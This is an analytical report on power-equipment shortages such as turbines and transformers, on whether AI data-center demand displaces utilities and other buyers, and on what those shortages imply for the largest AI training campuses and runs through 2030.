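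NextEra's chief executive told investors in early 2025 that a large developer can build a solar project in about 18 months. With a 160-week wait for a step-up transformer, the developer must order it about 19 months before construction starts, when the project may not yet have a permit or a customer. NextEra can do that because it has many projects and can send the transformer to whichever is ready. Ordering early is much riskier for a developer with only one solar farm, which has no other project that could use the transformer.

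Data centers need step-down transformers, while solar and wind farms need step-up ones (Fortune, 2024). Wood Mackenzie lists data centers and new factories together as a source of demand for distribution transformers, breakers, switchgear and wire, but not for large power transformers. Data centers are therefore more likely to compete with renewable developers for breakers than for step-up transformers, where those developers have mainly been competing with each other.

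Data-center developers increasingly need the same equipment as utilities and renewable projects. Some are buying transformers for their own power plants, according to Reuters' *US power transformer buyers scramble for imports, factory slots* (2026). The South Korean manufacturer LS Electric also has a $312 million contract with a US utility for 525,000-volt transformers that will serve one large data center, with deliveries from 2027 to 2029. Factory time used for that order isn't available for building wind-farm transformers.

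pv magazine describes power developers and data centers competing for production slots and calls transformers the main bottleneck for renewables, but doesn't name a project that lost its slot. Such projects may well exist. A small developer that gives up on a solar farm has no regulator demanding a letter, and it may never learn who bought the breaker.

### Buyers in poorer countries

Vietnam and the Philippines plan large gas plants fueled by imported liquefied natural gas (LNG). Many are at an early stage and probably have no turbines on order, and the turbine shortage is likely to lengthen delays that already last several years, according to IEEFA's *Global gas turbine shortages add to LNG challenges* (2025). Argus Media reports that buyers worldwide ordered about 80 GW of turbines in 2024, when the three largest manufacturers could make an estimated 30 GW a year.

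Daily Guardian's *Global gas turbine shortage threatens energy goals in Asia* goes further and describes both countries as "being priced out". It attributes the surge in orders to the United States and the Middle East, driven by coal retirements as well as data centers. According to the article, developers also struggle to raise money without long-term contracts to sell their power, so many of these plants might have failed even in a normal turbine market.

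Gas was losing its appeal for other reasons too. Gas Processing News' *U.S.-driven gas turbine crunch may speed global clean power uptake* (2026) cites volatile fuel prices and importers' fear of depending on unfriendly suppliers. GE Vernova reported new contracts in Vietnam in 2026, so the country still has some access to turbines.

| Case | Same equipment? | Lost to a data center? | Would have gone ahead? | Evidence of displacement |
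|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightpeak's two gas projects, Texas | Yes | Plausible, but no buyer identified | Probably | Moderate, for delay |
| Engie's Perseus plant, Texas | Probably | Plausible, but no buyer identified | Uncertain | Weak |
| Constellation's and WattBridge's plants, Texas | Yes | No sign of it | Uncertain | None |
| Duke's Cayuga plant, Indiana | Yes | No sign of it | Duke still plans it | None; higher cost |
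| Roseville Electric, California | Yes | No sign of it | Yes, with earlier orders | None; higher cost and risk |
| Solar, wind and storage projects | Partly | Plausible | Varies | Weak; no project identified |
| Gas plants in Vietnam and the Philippines | Yes | Plausible for some | Doubtful | Weak |

None of these cases meets all three conditions. The evidence is thin partly because contracts are private, and partly because small developers and foreign buyers, who are the most likely to lose out, have the least reason to document it.

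### Data centers' share of the equipment market

A larger market share for data centers wouldn't necessarily leave other buyers with less equipment than they get now. Wood Mackenzie projects that data centers could take up to 40 percent of the US electrical equipment market by 2030, up from just under 2 percent in 2020, but only in what it calls accelerated scenarios, according to the American Public Power Association. In those scenarios, the shortage eases because manufacturers expand quickly and developers find ways around the grid.

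*The US data centre electrical equipment market*, by McNutt, Boucher and Dudley, projects that US data centers will grow from about 24 GW in 2026 to about 95 GW by 2030 in its more cautious scenario, where waits of 18 to 36 months persist. The usual headline figure is 110 GW. The study warns that not every planned project will get built.

Published dollar figures don't match well. Bloomberg's *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion* (2026, corrected) gives up to $65 billion for data centers out of a total of up to $215 billion, which is 30 percent rather than 40. It puts data-center spending in 2025 at $2.6 billion, while the American Public Power Association describes a market growing from $20 billion.

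The unit counts, which cover only hyperscale data centers, reveal something about the method:

| Equipment in hyperscale data centers | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Padmount transformers (cabinets that lower medium voltage for a building) | 1,573 | 9,395 |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | 786 | 4,698 |
| Power distribution units | 1,966 | 11,745 |
| Panel boards | 5,111 | Over 30,500 |

Each count rises almost exactly sixfold, and there are two padmount transformers for each unit of switchgear in both years. The model apparently multiplies expected data-center capacity by a fixed amount of each type of equipment per megawatt. Its estimates are only as accurate as the capacity forecast, and they don't account for designs that use less equipment.

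Padmount transformers are also much smaller than the large transformers and high-voltage breakers with the longest queues. Local utilities buy them too, to serve neighborhoods and shops. A manufacturers' representative told Utility Dive that backlogs for these distribution transformers run a year or more, about twice the historical norm, though they have shortened lately. A sixfold rise in hyperscale demand could lengthen them again.

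Penrod reports that Hubbell's sales to data centers rose more than 80 percent in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, while its sales to utilities slowed somewhat. These figures are not enough to show that data centers crowded out utilities. They cover only one supplier, which was also short of components for meters, a product utilities buy. If data centers had taken production slots from utilities, we would expect utilities to be waiting longer for Hubbell's products, not just buying less.

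### Whether today's orders pay for tomorrow's factories

Large orders may eventually help the buyers they delay. Long-term agreements and sales of future production slots give manufacturers the "financial certainty needed to invest" in expansion, a procurement manager at the engineering firm Burns & McDonnell told Reuters. A utility that waits an extra year in 2027 could get its next transformer sooner from a factory that AI orders helped finance.

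Manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to American transformer production since 2023, according to Foley & Lardner. Hitachi Energy's $457 million plant in South Boston, Virginia, is due to open in 2028 and should become the country's largest plant for large power transformers. A $106 million component plant in Tennessee should be finished by mid-2027. Hitachi will also double its US output of small and medium-sized power transformers at a site in Mississippi, according to Utility Dive's *Microsoft could challenge data center cost allocation* (2026).

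Siemens Energy's plant in Charlotte, North Carolina, should eventually make 57 large transformers a year. Foley & Lardner expects production to start in early 2027, while Reuters reported in May that the plant would open in 2026. If production starts in early 2027 and rises steadily to the full rate by the end of 2028, the plant will have made about 114 transformers by the end of 2029.

Wood Mackenzie's headline forecast implies 86 GW of new data centers. The sites alone would need about 290 transformers of 300 MW each, with no spares. The Charlotte plant could supply about 40 percent of those if it had no other customers. The power plants that feed the data centers would need transformers too.

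New transformer factories will relieve utilities before 2030 only if they open on time, have enough steel and trained workers, and still have production slots to sell. The last condition may be the hardest to meet, because the buyers whose deposits pay for a factory usually expect its first few years of output. A consultant at Burns & McDonnell told Reuters that current expansions are unlikely to fully close the gap within five years.

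The timing is worse for turbines. Electrical Contractor's *Meeting the Moment* reports that Siemens Energy plans to invest $1 billion and that Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity through 2028. But heavy-duty turbines enter service about two years after delivery, so extra machines would have to ship by the end of 2027 to produce power before 2030. GE Vernova's planned increases for 2028 and 2030 come too late to meet that deadline.

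The new factories are partly a response to utility demand. S&P Global expects US utilities to invest about $1.3 trillion from 2026 through 2030, according to Foley & Lardner, and that spending alone would have justified a good deal of expansion. Utilities would gain most if AI demand fell just after the factories opened, because manufacturers would then have spare capacity and few other customers. Manufacturers know this, which is one reason they expand more slowly than the queue of orders would seem to justify.

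### From equipment prices to household bills

Higher equipment prices alone raise bills slowly, because customers repay the cost of a utility's equipment over decades. US utilities spent $13.6 billion on line transformers and distribution-substation equipment in 2023. If all of that equipment had become 77 percent more expensive since 2019, as power transformers did by 2025, the increase would account for $5.9 billion of the spending. Repaying that over 30 years at 7 percent would cost about $480 million a year, or less than $4 per household when spread over roughly 130 million households. Each later year of purchases would add a similar amount.

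A shortage of turbines can cost customers far more by keeping new power plants off the market. PJM, which runs the grid for 67 million people in and around the mid-Atlantic states, pays plants to be available, at prices set by auction. The price reached $333.44 per megawatt-day in December 2025, up from $28.92 three auctions earlier, according to the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *How Data Centers, Copper Thieves, and Pipeline Physics Are Converging*. A cooperative buying 100 MW of capacity would pay about $12.2 million a year instead of $1.1 million.

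PJM's independent monitor attributed about 40 percent of the auction's $16.4 billion cost to forecasts of data-center demand. That share comes to almost $100 per resident, though businesses pay part of it. A price that high would normally attract new plants, which would bring it down. Because heavy-duty turbines take about five years to enter service, the price can stay high for much longer. Cooperatives that host no data centers and have ordered no turbines also pay the higher price.

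Data centers don't raise bills everywhere. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found that rates rose only slightly on average in a subset of US counties after the first data center arrived. A large customer helps pay for lines and substations that the utility has to maintain anyway, so Pomerantz argues that data centers could lower other customers' rates under the right rules.

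### Rules on cost and rules on access

Most of the rules adopted so far concern who pays. State regulators approve large-load tariffs, which set standard terms for what a data center pays for its electricity and the infrastructure built to serve it. These tariffs improve on private deals, but one without a minimum payment or contract length can still leave other customers paying for a plant if the data center closes.

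Regulators can also make a data center pay directly for equipment it needs. Regulators in Virginia have ordered that some transmission costs be directly assigned, and in September 2026 Microsoft was keeping its option to appeal open, Utility Dive reports. Some utilities ask customers to pay in advance for equipment with long lead times, which protects everyone else if the project fails. Paying in advance may also get the data center its transformer sooner, since the utility can order without risking its own money.

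In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI pledged to pay for the power and grid upgrades their facilities need. The pledge isn't a contract, and it doesn't cover the higher capacity prices that their combined demand causes. The companies also promised to finance and build new generation, according to CUNY's *As data centers reshape US energy markets* (2026). A company that keeps this promise by building gas plants has to buy turbines, so a pledge that protects households from some data center costs can also make their utility wait longer for turbines.

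Rules on access are much rarer. The strongest is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the federal government move some orders ahead of others. In March 2026, President Trump authorized the Department of Energy to use this power for energy needs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. Under the department's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), a supplier must fill a priority-rated order even if that delays earlier unrated orders. The department treats any broader attempt to control who gets equipment as an "extraordinary" request.

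A rating could in principle get a rural utility its transformer ahead of a richer buyer. But the order describes how to request one and doesn't rank utilities above data centers. A data center could also request a rating on national-security grounds, an argument the Justice Department has already made for xAI's turbines.

The act also lets the government pay for new factories, which would help utilities without taking equipment from other buyers. An advocate at the Center for Biological Diversity told Utility Dive in April 2026 that about $323 million remained for such uses that fiscal year, less than the cost of Hitachi's plant in Virginia. Congress has separately given the Department of Energy $375 million for the transformer and grid-component supply chain.

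## Whether shortages cap one campus or slow the whole buildout

Governments have made few rules about who gets scarce equipment, so a national shortage could delay hundreds of data centers while the largest training campus opens on time.

Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks the growth of AI, are among the optimists about power. In a December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, which appears in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and two colleagues argued that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think". They were writing about the whole country. The narrower claim that shortages don't cap a leading campus is easier to defend, and it needs only three premises:

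1. The campus takes a small share of the equipment that factories make in a year.
2. Its owner gains more from early delivery than rival buyers do.
3. Suppliers will let such a buyer have equipment sooner.

Ostrovsky, also at Epoch, supports the premise about the owner's gain by pointing out that energy costs little compared with chips. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) comes close to supporting the premise about suppliers. It reports that manufacturers now allocate capacity through prepayments, which shuts out buyers with less capital.

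### The case that electricity is the limit

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, takes the opposite view in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*. OpenAI, which would benefit from federal help with power, funded the work.

CSIS concludes that the United States has effectively no spare generating capacity, so every new gigawatt of data centers requires a new gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region. The combined maximum output of American power plants has grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, but the capacity the grid can count on when demand peaks has stayed flat or fallen as wind and solar replaced coal. PJM counts only 34 percent of an onshore wind farm's maximum output and 13 percent of a solar farm's toward its peak needs, compared with 84 percent of a coal plant's. Gas plants are the quickest large source of dependable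 supply, but one whose owner ordered turbines when CSIS was writing was unlikely to open before 2030.

A cruder version of the argument compares the power AI chips would draw with the country's average output, which is well under half of the plants' combined maximum because many of them run mainly when demand is high. Average output is about 500 GW. Fifteen million H100s would draw about 30 GW, at 2 kilowatts each including cooling and other hardware. That would add 6 percent to demand, which is a lot for an industry that barely grew for two decades.

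The claim that there is no spare capacity applies to peak hours, which a training campus can often avoid by pausing or switching to its own generators. The rest of the time, it can use plants that would otherwise be idle. Meta already accepts occasional outages at many of its AI data centers. But some of the idle plants are old or have permits that limit their running hours, and a campus still needs a line to reach them. Works in Progress says America has the electricity, and the problem is getting it to the data centers.

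CSIS also reports that hyperscalers couldn't get enough electricity to run the chips they already owned, which shows that money doesn't always buy power. But a company that is short of power across its fleet can still give its largest campus priority, so the shortage is better evidence of a slower buildout than of a cap on one site.

### Turbines and transformers for 5 GW

According to CSIS, the Stargate partners were already anticipating 5 GW data centers. If that figure is facility power, which includes cooling and electrical losses, then at the IEA's ratio a campus that generated all its own electricity would need 6.5 to 8.5 GW of turbines, including spares.

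If the campus took all its power from the grid, it would need 17 transformers of 300 MW each, or 34 if every one had a duplicate. A campus with its own plant would need one transformer for each generator. With 35 turbines, as planned at Amazon's GW Ranch site, it would need 35 transformers, about as many as the 34 for a grid-powered campus with duplicates.

| What a 5 GW campus needs | Amount | Compared with one supplier | Compared with the leading turbine makers |
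|---|---|---|---|
| Turbines, all delivered in one year | 6.5–8.5 GW | 33–43% of GE Vernova's planned rate of 20 GW a year | 11–17% of 50–60 GW a year |
| The same turbines, delivered over three years | 2.2–2.8 GW a year | 11–14% | 4–6% |
| Large transformers | 17–34 | Four to seven months' output of Siemens Energy's Charlotte plant at its full planned rate | – |
| Substation and other electrical equipment | $1–1.5 billion | 4–6% of GE Vernova's yearly electrification orders at the rate of early 2026 | – |

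The premise that a leading campus needs only a small share of turbine supply holds at 1 GW, which takes about 3 percent of the leading makers' yearly output. At 5 GW, it holds only if deliveries are spread over several years, as they usually would be, since large campuses open one building at a time. The electrical equipment is a small part of one large supplier's orders, though a new factory would need more than half a year to make 34 large transformers.

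A late buyer's order, however, should be compared with unsold output rather than total output, because other buyers have already reserved most of the total. In April 2026, GE Vernova had about 10 GW of turbines left to sell for 2029 and 2030 combined. One 5 GW campus would have taken 65 to 85 percent of them.

### When the rival is another AI developer

AI developers gain more from early delivery than most utilities. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over its life, or $5,000 per kilowatt, well above what a gas plant would earn in that year. But the next bidder for a delivery slot may be another data-center company with as much to gain. Developers have proposed more than 130 GW of on-site power across the United States, according to Rabobank's *The sprint* (2026). Supplying all of it with turbines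 would take more than two years of the leading makers' worldwide production.

Imagine six developers that each want a 5 GW campus with its own gas plant by about 2031. At 1.5 GW of turbines per gigawatt of load, each needs 7.5 GW of turbines and together they need 45 GW. The result depends on how many turbines manufacturers still have to sell for the right years:

| Turbines still unsold | Campus power they can support in total | Largest campus if one developer fills its order first | Largest campus if all six share equally |
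|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GW | 6.7 GW | 5 GW | 1.1 GW |
| 20 GW | 13.3 GW | 5 GW | 2.2 GW |
| 30 GW | 20 GW | 5 GW | 3.3 GW |
| 45 GW | 30 GW | 5 GW | 5 GW |

With 10 GW of turbines unsold, the six developers can power just over a fifth of the computing they wanted. If one developer gets most of the turbines, it can still power its full campus, so the shortage severely slows the whole buildout without capping the largest site. If manufacturers divide the turbines evenly, each developer can power only about 1.1 GW, slightly less than today's largest campus can draw.

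The lowest estimate of what a year's head start is worth to an AI developer is $1,100 per kilowatt, or $5.5 billion for a 5 GW campus. That is about 2 percent of the $250 billion the campus would cost at Nvidia's estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt. All six developers could pay that, so who gets the equipment first would probably depend on other things, such as who reserved first, who has a site ready and whose credit the manufacturer trusts.

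The case is too strict in some ways, because the developers could buy engines or fuel cells, get part of their supply from the grid, or wait for the next year's turbines. If 30 GW were available in each of the two years, four developers would open on time and two would open a year late.

A developer that can't get equipment can also rent computing from a company that did. Anthropic and Google both rent computing from SpaceX, so a 5 GW campus could train models for a company that never got a turbine slot.

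### Slots that already have owners

The premise that suppliers will serve a rich buyer sooner is the weakest of the three, at least for heavy-duty turbines. By the end of 2026, GE Vernova should have contracts for about as much as it plans to make through 2031. It can't give a newcomer an early slot that another customer has reserved unless that customer agrees. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that when an order falls through, the slot goes to the next buyer in line. If that is right, a rich buyer who orders late still has to wait behind earlier ones.

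Early ordering often explains what looks like special treatment. Hyperscalers now secure transformers and switchgear while they are still deciding what a project will be. For on-site power systems, Knuhtsen and colleagues have heard that prepayments of 10 to 15 percent are standard. That is lower than the 20 to 25 percent GE Vernova described for its turbines, perhaps because smaller machines are easier to resell.

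A developer with many projects can also shift equipment from the others to one of them. Epoch AI expects Stargate to exceed 9 GW by 2029 across seven American sites. If half of the equipment for those sites could serve a single campus, the partners could build a campus of about 4.5 GW without outbidding anyone, but they would have to shrink or delay the other six. Turbines are easier to reassign this way than transformers, whose designs depend on the local voltage.

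Companies that can't get early slots look elsewhere. Crusoe has refurbished transformers from closed power plants, according to Transformer Technology's *Bloomberg* (2026). Knuhtsen and colleagues think xAI probably uses transformers or breakers from the Chinese manufacturer Sieyuan, and say some hyperscalers buy directly from Chinese factories, though few admit it. An OpenAI manager told The Information that transformers were so hard to get that the company had almost considered assembling its own. A company with OpenAI's backing wouldn't have come close to considering this if suppliers readily moved it to the front of the line.

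Paying the transformer maker may not help if the delay is further up the supply chain. Knuhtsen and colleagues report waits of three to five years for bushings from the German company Reinhausen. These insulated connectors go into tap changers, which adjust a transformer's voltage, and one missing set can delay the whole transformer.

### How fast the largest campuses have grown

In November 2026, the largest AI data center was Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, with about 1,037 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Colossus 2 had about 946 MW and Stargate's Abilene campus about 824 MW. IT power covers only the computing hardware. New Carlisle's total facility power would be about 1,240 MW with Epoch's usual overhead allowance for an Amazon site.

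These estimates are based largely on permits, company statements and satellite images of cooling equipment. Epoch expects about 80 percent of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle could easily have between 740 and 1,450 MW, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

The size of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, by Epoch's count, and is now about seven times what it was then. Waits for turbines and large transformers lasted years throughout that period. Shortages may have slowed the largest campuses, but those campuses still grew very fast.

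Current plans fall short of that trend. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would reach about 3.6 GW of IT power in the spring of 2028 and pass 4.2 GW, equivalent to a campus of roughly 5 GW, that July. The largest plan Epoch tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should have about 2.26 GW when finished in the second quarter of 2028. New Carlisle should reach 1.93 GW that year. Doubling from today's record to Fairwater's planned size would take about 16 months rather than ten.

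That slowdown doesn't establish a cap, because Epoch includes a planned site only after construction has started and only if it has a significant chance of completion. A campus that opens in late 2028 may not have started construction yet, so the ranking would omit it. The plans also reflect how much their owners want to spend, and the ranking doesn't separate limits on spending from limits on equipment.

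Build times allow for such a late arrival. Epoch AI (2025) found that developers can build gigawatt-scale data centers in two years or less, measured from the first visible land clearing or construction to the date when facility power reaches 1 GW. A developer may have bought land and reserved turbines long before that first visible work, and Knuhtsen and colleagues put the time from land purchase to delivery at more than four years in some cases. A two-year build therefore shows that the equipment was there when the developer needed it, but it is little evidence of how long ago someone ordered it.

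Even the leaders fall slightly behind schedule. Abilene's builders expected 1.2 GW by mid-2026. Epoch's estimate for November works out to 1.0 to 1.15 GW with cooling and losses, so the campus was probably some months late, though the margin of error includes 1.2 GW.

### Where the claim that half of projects are late came from

In April 2026, several news outlets reported that about half of the American data centers due that year would be delayed or canceled. Knuhtsen and colleagues trace the claim to a Bloomberg article of April 1. Semafor repeated Bloomberg's explanation, a shortage of electrical equipment and a reliance on Chinese imports.

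Bloomberg's figure came from Sightline Climate, a research firm. Sightline's *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) counted at least 16 GW of large data centers due in 2026, in about 140 projects. Only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW showed no visible progress, though such projects typically take 12 to 18 months to build. In 2025, 26 percent of expected capacity slipped, and another 10 percent of projects quietly moved their dates. Wang wrote that, given that record, it "wouldn't be surprising" if 30 to 50 percent of the 2026 capacity was late.

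The figure was a forecast made in February, based on construction status and past delays. It was global (Sightline Climate, 2026), although most of the capacity under construction was in the United States. It included no estimate of how much of the delay would come from equipment. Latitude Media (2026) lists power constraints and local opposition alongside equipment shortages, and reports that Sightline had found only nine outright cancellations.

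In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the same forecast from a firm called Currence. The 777 projects, 16 GW due and 5 GW under construction all match Sightline's February numbers, so this isn't independent confirmation.

Knuhtsen and colleagues think the forecast was badly wrong. They say that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction, and that most of the missing capacity was never going to open in 2026. One company announced a 5 GW campus, with 300 MW to open that year, but satellite images show no work at the site. Over six months, their own forecast of the capacity hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by about 1 percent, and their forecast for rented data centers changed by less than 5 percent. They sell that forecast, so they have a reason to criticize a rival's.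 Its stability shows only that delays didn't surprise them, since they had already assumed later dates for weak projects.

Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) gives a better idea of how unusual the delays are. Historically, about 72 percent of data centers due within a year opened on time. Goldman expects about 60 percent to do so over the coming year and 50 percent over two years. A project that opens three months late counts as delayed. The one-year forecast is therefore about 12 percentage points below the historical rate. Goldman calls supply chain and labor shortages the most common causes of delay but doesn't separate their effects. Equipment shortages probably account for some of the 12-point drop and some of the usual delays.

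Late equipment deliveries caused about a third of the delay in building the first 50 MW of a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius. The developer, DataOne, planned to finish the building in four months, but it took 10 or 11. Late deliveries from suppliers added two months, and installing and testing the cooling and electrical systems also took longer than planned. Construction was still very quick by normal standards.

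Meanwhile, the buildout as a whole keeps growing. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) quotes Wang as saying that additions set a record in 2025 and were on track to beat it in 2026. In the United States, Goldman counted 8.5 GW of new capacity in 2025 and expected 13.7 GW in 2026, after allowing for delays. For 2027, one industry forecast is 37 GW, but developers hadn't begun clearing land for about 20 GW of that by early August, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026). SynMax, which tracks construction by satellite, expects completions in the low 20s of GW. If these figures are roughly right, annual US additions are far below what has been announced but are rising by about 60 percent a year.

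Wang told Latitude Media that delays appear to be worst among smaller and newer companies. This could be because shortages hurt ordinary projects more than leading campuses. A simpler explanation is that newcomers set unrealistic dates, which Knuhtsen and colleagues document at length, so this pattern isn't strong evidence that the leaders took the newcomers' equipment.

A national shortfall also doesn't determine which projects go without power. Bank of America projects a gap of more than 100 GW, equal to more than twenty 5 GW campuses. Levitt and Giuffre, of S&P Global, expect data-center growth to exceed what the grid can generate and deliver, but they don't conclude that the demand will go unmet. They expect buyers to pay a premium for sources that avoid the grid's most constrained hours and places, or that don't need the grid. Anthropic has estimated that American AI will need at least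 50 GW by 2028. The largest campus today uses about 2.5 percent of that, so one site could double in size even if the industry fell far short of 50 GW.

### Transmission lines and pipelines

Some limits on a single campus have little to do with factory output. Oracle's Larry Ellison talked of as many as 20 buildings at Abilene, but the Texas grid operator could supply only eight until new transmission lines were ready. People involved told The Information that the lines would take several years. If all the buildings are alike, the other twelve would need 1.8 GW.

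This is close to a real cap, because paying more for transformers would not produce a new transmission line. The developers could still build a power plant for the remaining buildings. Without grid support, that plant would need 2.3 to 3.1 GW of turbines, so a transmission shortage would increase demand for turbines.

Elsewhere the wait for a line can be longer. Knuhtsen and colleagues report grid-connection times of seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. According to CSIS, some projects that PJM has approved still face state siting disputes. One is the Piedmont Reliability Project, a planned line in Maryland that would bring more power toward Northern Virginia. A developer that offers to pay for such a line still can't buy the consent of every landowner and county on the route, and the utility usually has to build it.

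On-site gas plants avoid the transmission queue but need a pipeline. Oracle and the developer STACK planned a Stargate campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, with two separate gas plants. They asked state regulators to treat each plant as a minor source of pollution, which must emit less than 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. One application listed 34 turbines of two models, "depending on availability for purchase", which suggests that Oracle hadn't secured them.

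In April 2026, Oracle gave up on turbines and applied to use Bloom Energy fuel cells, with expected emissions of about 37 tons. The switch replaced the scarce machines and solved most of the permit problem. But the fuel cells would still need 400 billion Btu of gas a day, enough for about 2.5 GW at the efficiency of a combined-cycle plant, all delivered through one new pipeline.

The state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its trust land. Staff at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves interstate pipelines, objected that the project lacked a historic-preservation clearance. In May the commission opened a full review and demanded a study of other routes. The pipeline company replied that there was no workable alternative. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their estimate of first power from 2027 to 2029.

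That June, Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027. OpenAI and Oracle also told the Financial Times that their projects were on schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. In Epoch's November ranking, the New Mexico campus reaches 1,750 MW in 2028, before Knuhtsen and colleagues expect it to have any power. One of these dates is wrong by at least a year, and the pipeline review is the most likely reason. Meta may face a similar wait, because a federal review of a pipeline for one of its data centers is due early in 2027, according to Heatmap News' *Meta Data Center Federal Pipeline Review Due Early Next Year* (2026).

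### Workers, permits and neighbors

Labor is easier for a rich developer to buy. Fortune (2026) describes a national shortage of electricians, line workers and other trades. Employers at Abilene responded with high wages and on-site housing. As with turbine slots, one campus can get what it needs this way, but often at other projects' expense, because many of the workers leave those projects. Factory-built modules reduce the number of skilled workers a site needs, and Knuhtsen and colleagues say the hyperscalers that paid those wages are turning to such modules for their next sites.

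Permits depend more on location. SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Knuhtsen and colleagues work, says xAI chose a site on a state border to improve its chances of getting a permit early. When Tennessee couldn't issue one in time, the company put its power plant in Mississippi. A developer has to plan for this before it buys land, and few sites are close enough to a state border to offer a choice of regulators.

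Local opposition has stopped many proposals, though few that were far along. By April 2026, legislators in at least 12 states had filed bills to pause data-center construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues found that the bans local governments had passed covered places where almost no data centers were planned. They think opposition rarely stops a well-funded project but can add months of hearings and permit reviews, as it did in New Mexico.

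The risk may be growing. After the November 2026 elections, the energy analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 GW of planned data centers faced new political risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Much of that capacity is probably speculative. But Goldman had expected new power plants to keep up with data centers best in Texas and Georgia, so opposition there would threaten some of the sites with the easiest access to power.

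Developers who expect to lose a local vote often withdraw and apply where approval is more likely. This protects the company's total buildout better than it protects any one campus. If the new site is bare land that the developer doesn't yet own, starting over in 2027 could delay the opening past 2030. Hyperscalers reduce that risk by buying land in several places before they need it.

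## What this implies for the largest training runs by 2030

When a campus opens late or smaller than planned, its owner has to train smaller models or delay training. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. Models have generally improved as developers used more compute, so a power shortage can slow AI progress. The size of the slowdown depends on how many operations a megawatt can support.

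### From megawatts to operations

A run's compute is the product of four numbers:

> compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × duration in seconds

Power limits the number of chips a campus can run, which equals the campus's IT power divided by the power that each chip and its share of the server draw. Utilization, the fraction of the chips' top speed that a run achieves, is typically 30 to 40 percent, according to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper produced with Epoch AI.

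In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, meaning the computing power of that many H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, and 100 days last 8.64 million seconds. At 40 percent utilization, Hyperion could perform:

> 3.7 million × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^28 operations

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Hyperion could do 26 times as many in 100 days.

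The figure of 10^15 is for 16-bit arithmetic, which most developers used until recently. An H100 is about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers, and Epoch's campus data count chips by their 8-bit speed. A training run at Hyperion that used only 8-bit arithmetic could therefore reach about 2.5 × 10^28 operations if utilization didn't fall. This estimate and the 16-bit one both assume that Meta gives the whole campus to one run, which it may not do.

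Campuses with similar power can have very different amounts of computing. These figures combine Epoch AI's estimates from late November 2026 with the plan for Hyperion:

| Campus | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Hyperion (planned, 2028) | 1,632 | 3,700,000 | 2,270 |

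New Carlisle, which runs Amazon's own chips, has the most power but less computing than the other two operating sites. With Abilene's efficiency, it would have about 1.28 million H100-equivalents, 57 percent more than it has now, without another transformer or turbine. A developer that can't get more power can still add a lot of computing by replacing its chips.

### The forecast of 4 to 16 GW

EPRI and Epoch forecast in August 2025 that the largest training runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 GW each, including cooling. They started from about 100 MW in early 2025 and estimated how fast that would grow:

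> growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in duration × growth in energy efficiency)

A training run needs less power for the same compute if developers spread it over more days or use more efficient chips.

| Yearly growth | In the past | Assumed through 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2 times since 2018 | 4.2 times (3.6–4.9) |
| Energy efficiency | 26–40 percent | 33–52 percent |
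| Duration of the run | 26–50 percent | 10–20 percent |

The higher efficiency figure includes a gradual switch to 8-bit arithmetic. Training duration grows more slowly than before because many runs already last about 100 days, and a developer that trains for much longer risks releasing its model after its competitors. At the middle of each range, power grows by a factor of 4.2 ÷ (1.15 × 1.42), or about 2.6, each year.

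The forecast is based on many random combinations of values from these ranges. In the middle 80 percent of results, power grows 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. At those rates, 100 MW becomes 4 to 16 GW in a little under five years, so the forecast seems to describe the start of 2030. By the end of that year, the range would be more than twice as high.

The upper half of the range is less certain than the lower half. It depends on developers building larger clusters to make up for the slower growth in duration, but they might accept slower growth in compute instead. The forecast also describes what developers would want if past trends continued. EPRI didn't model in detail whether anyone could supply the power, and said it wasn't clear that 10 GW runs would be feasible by 2030.

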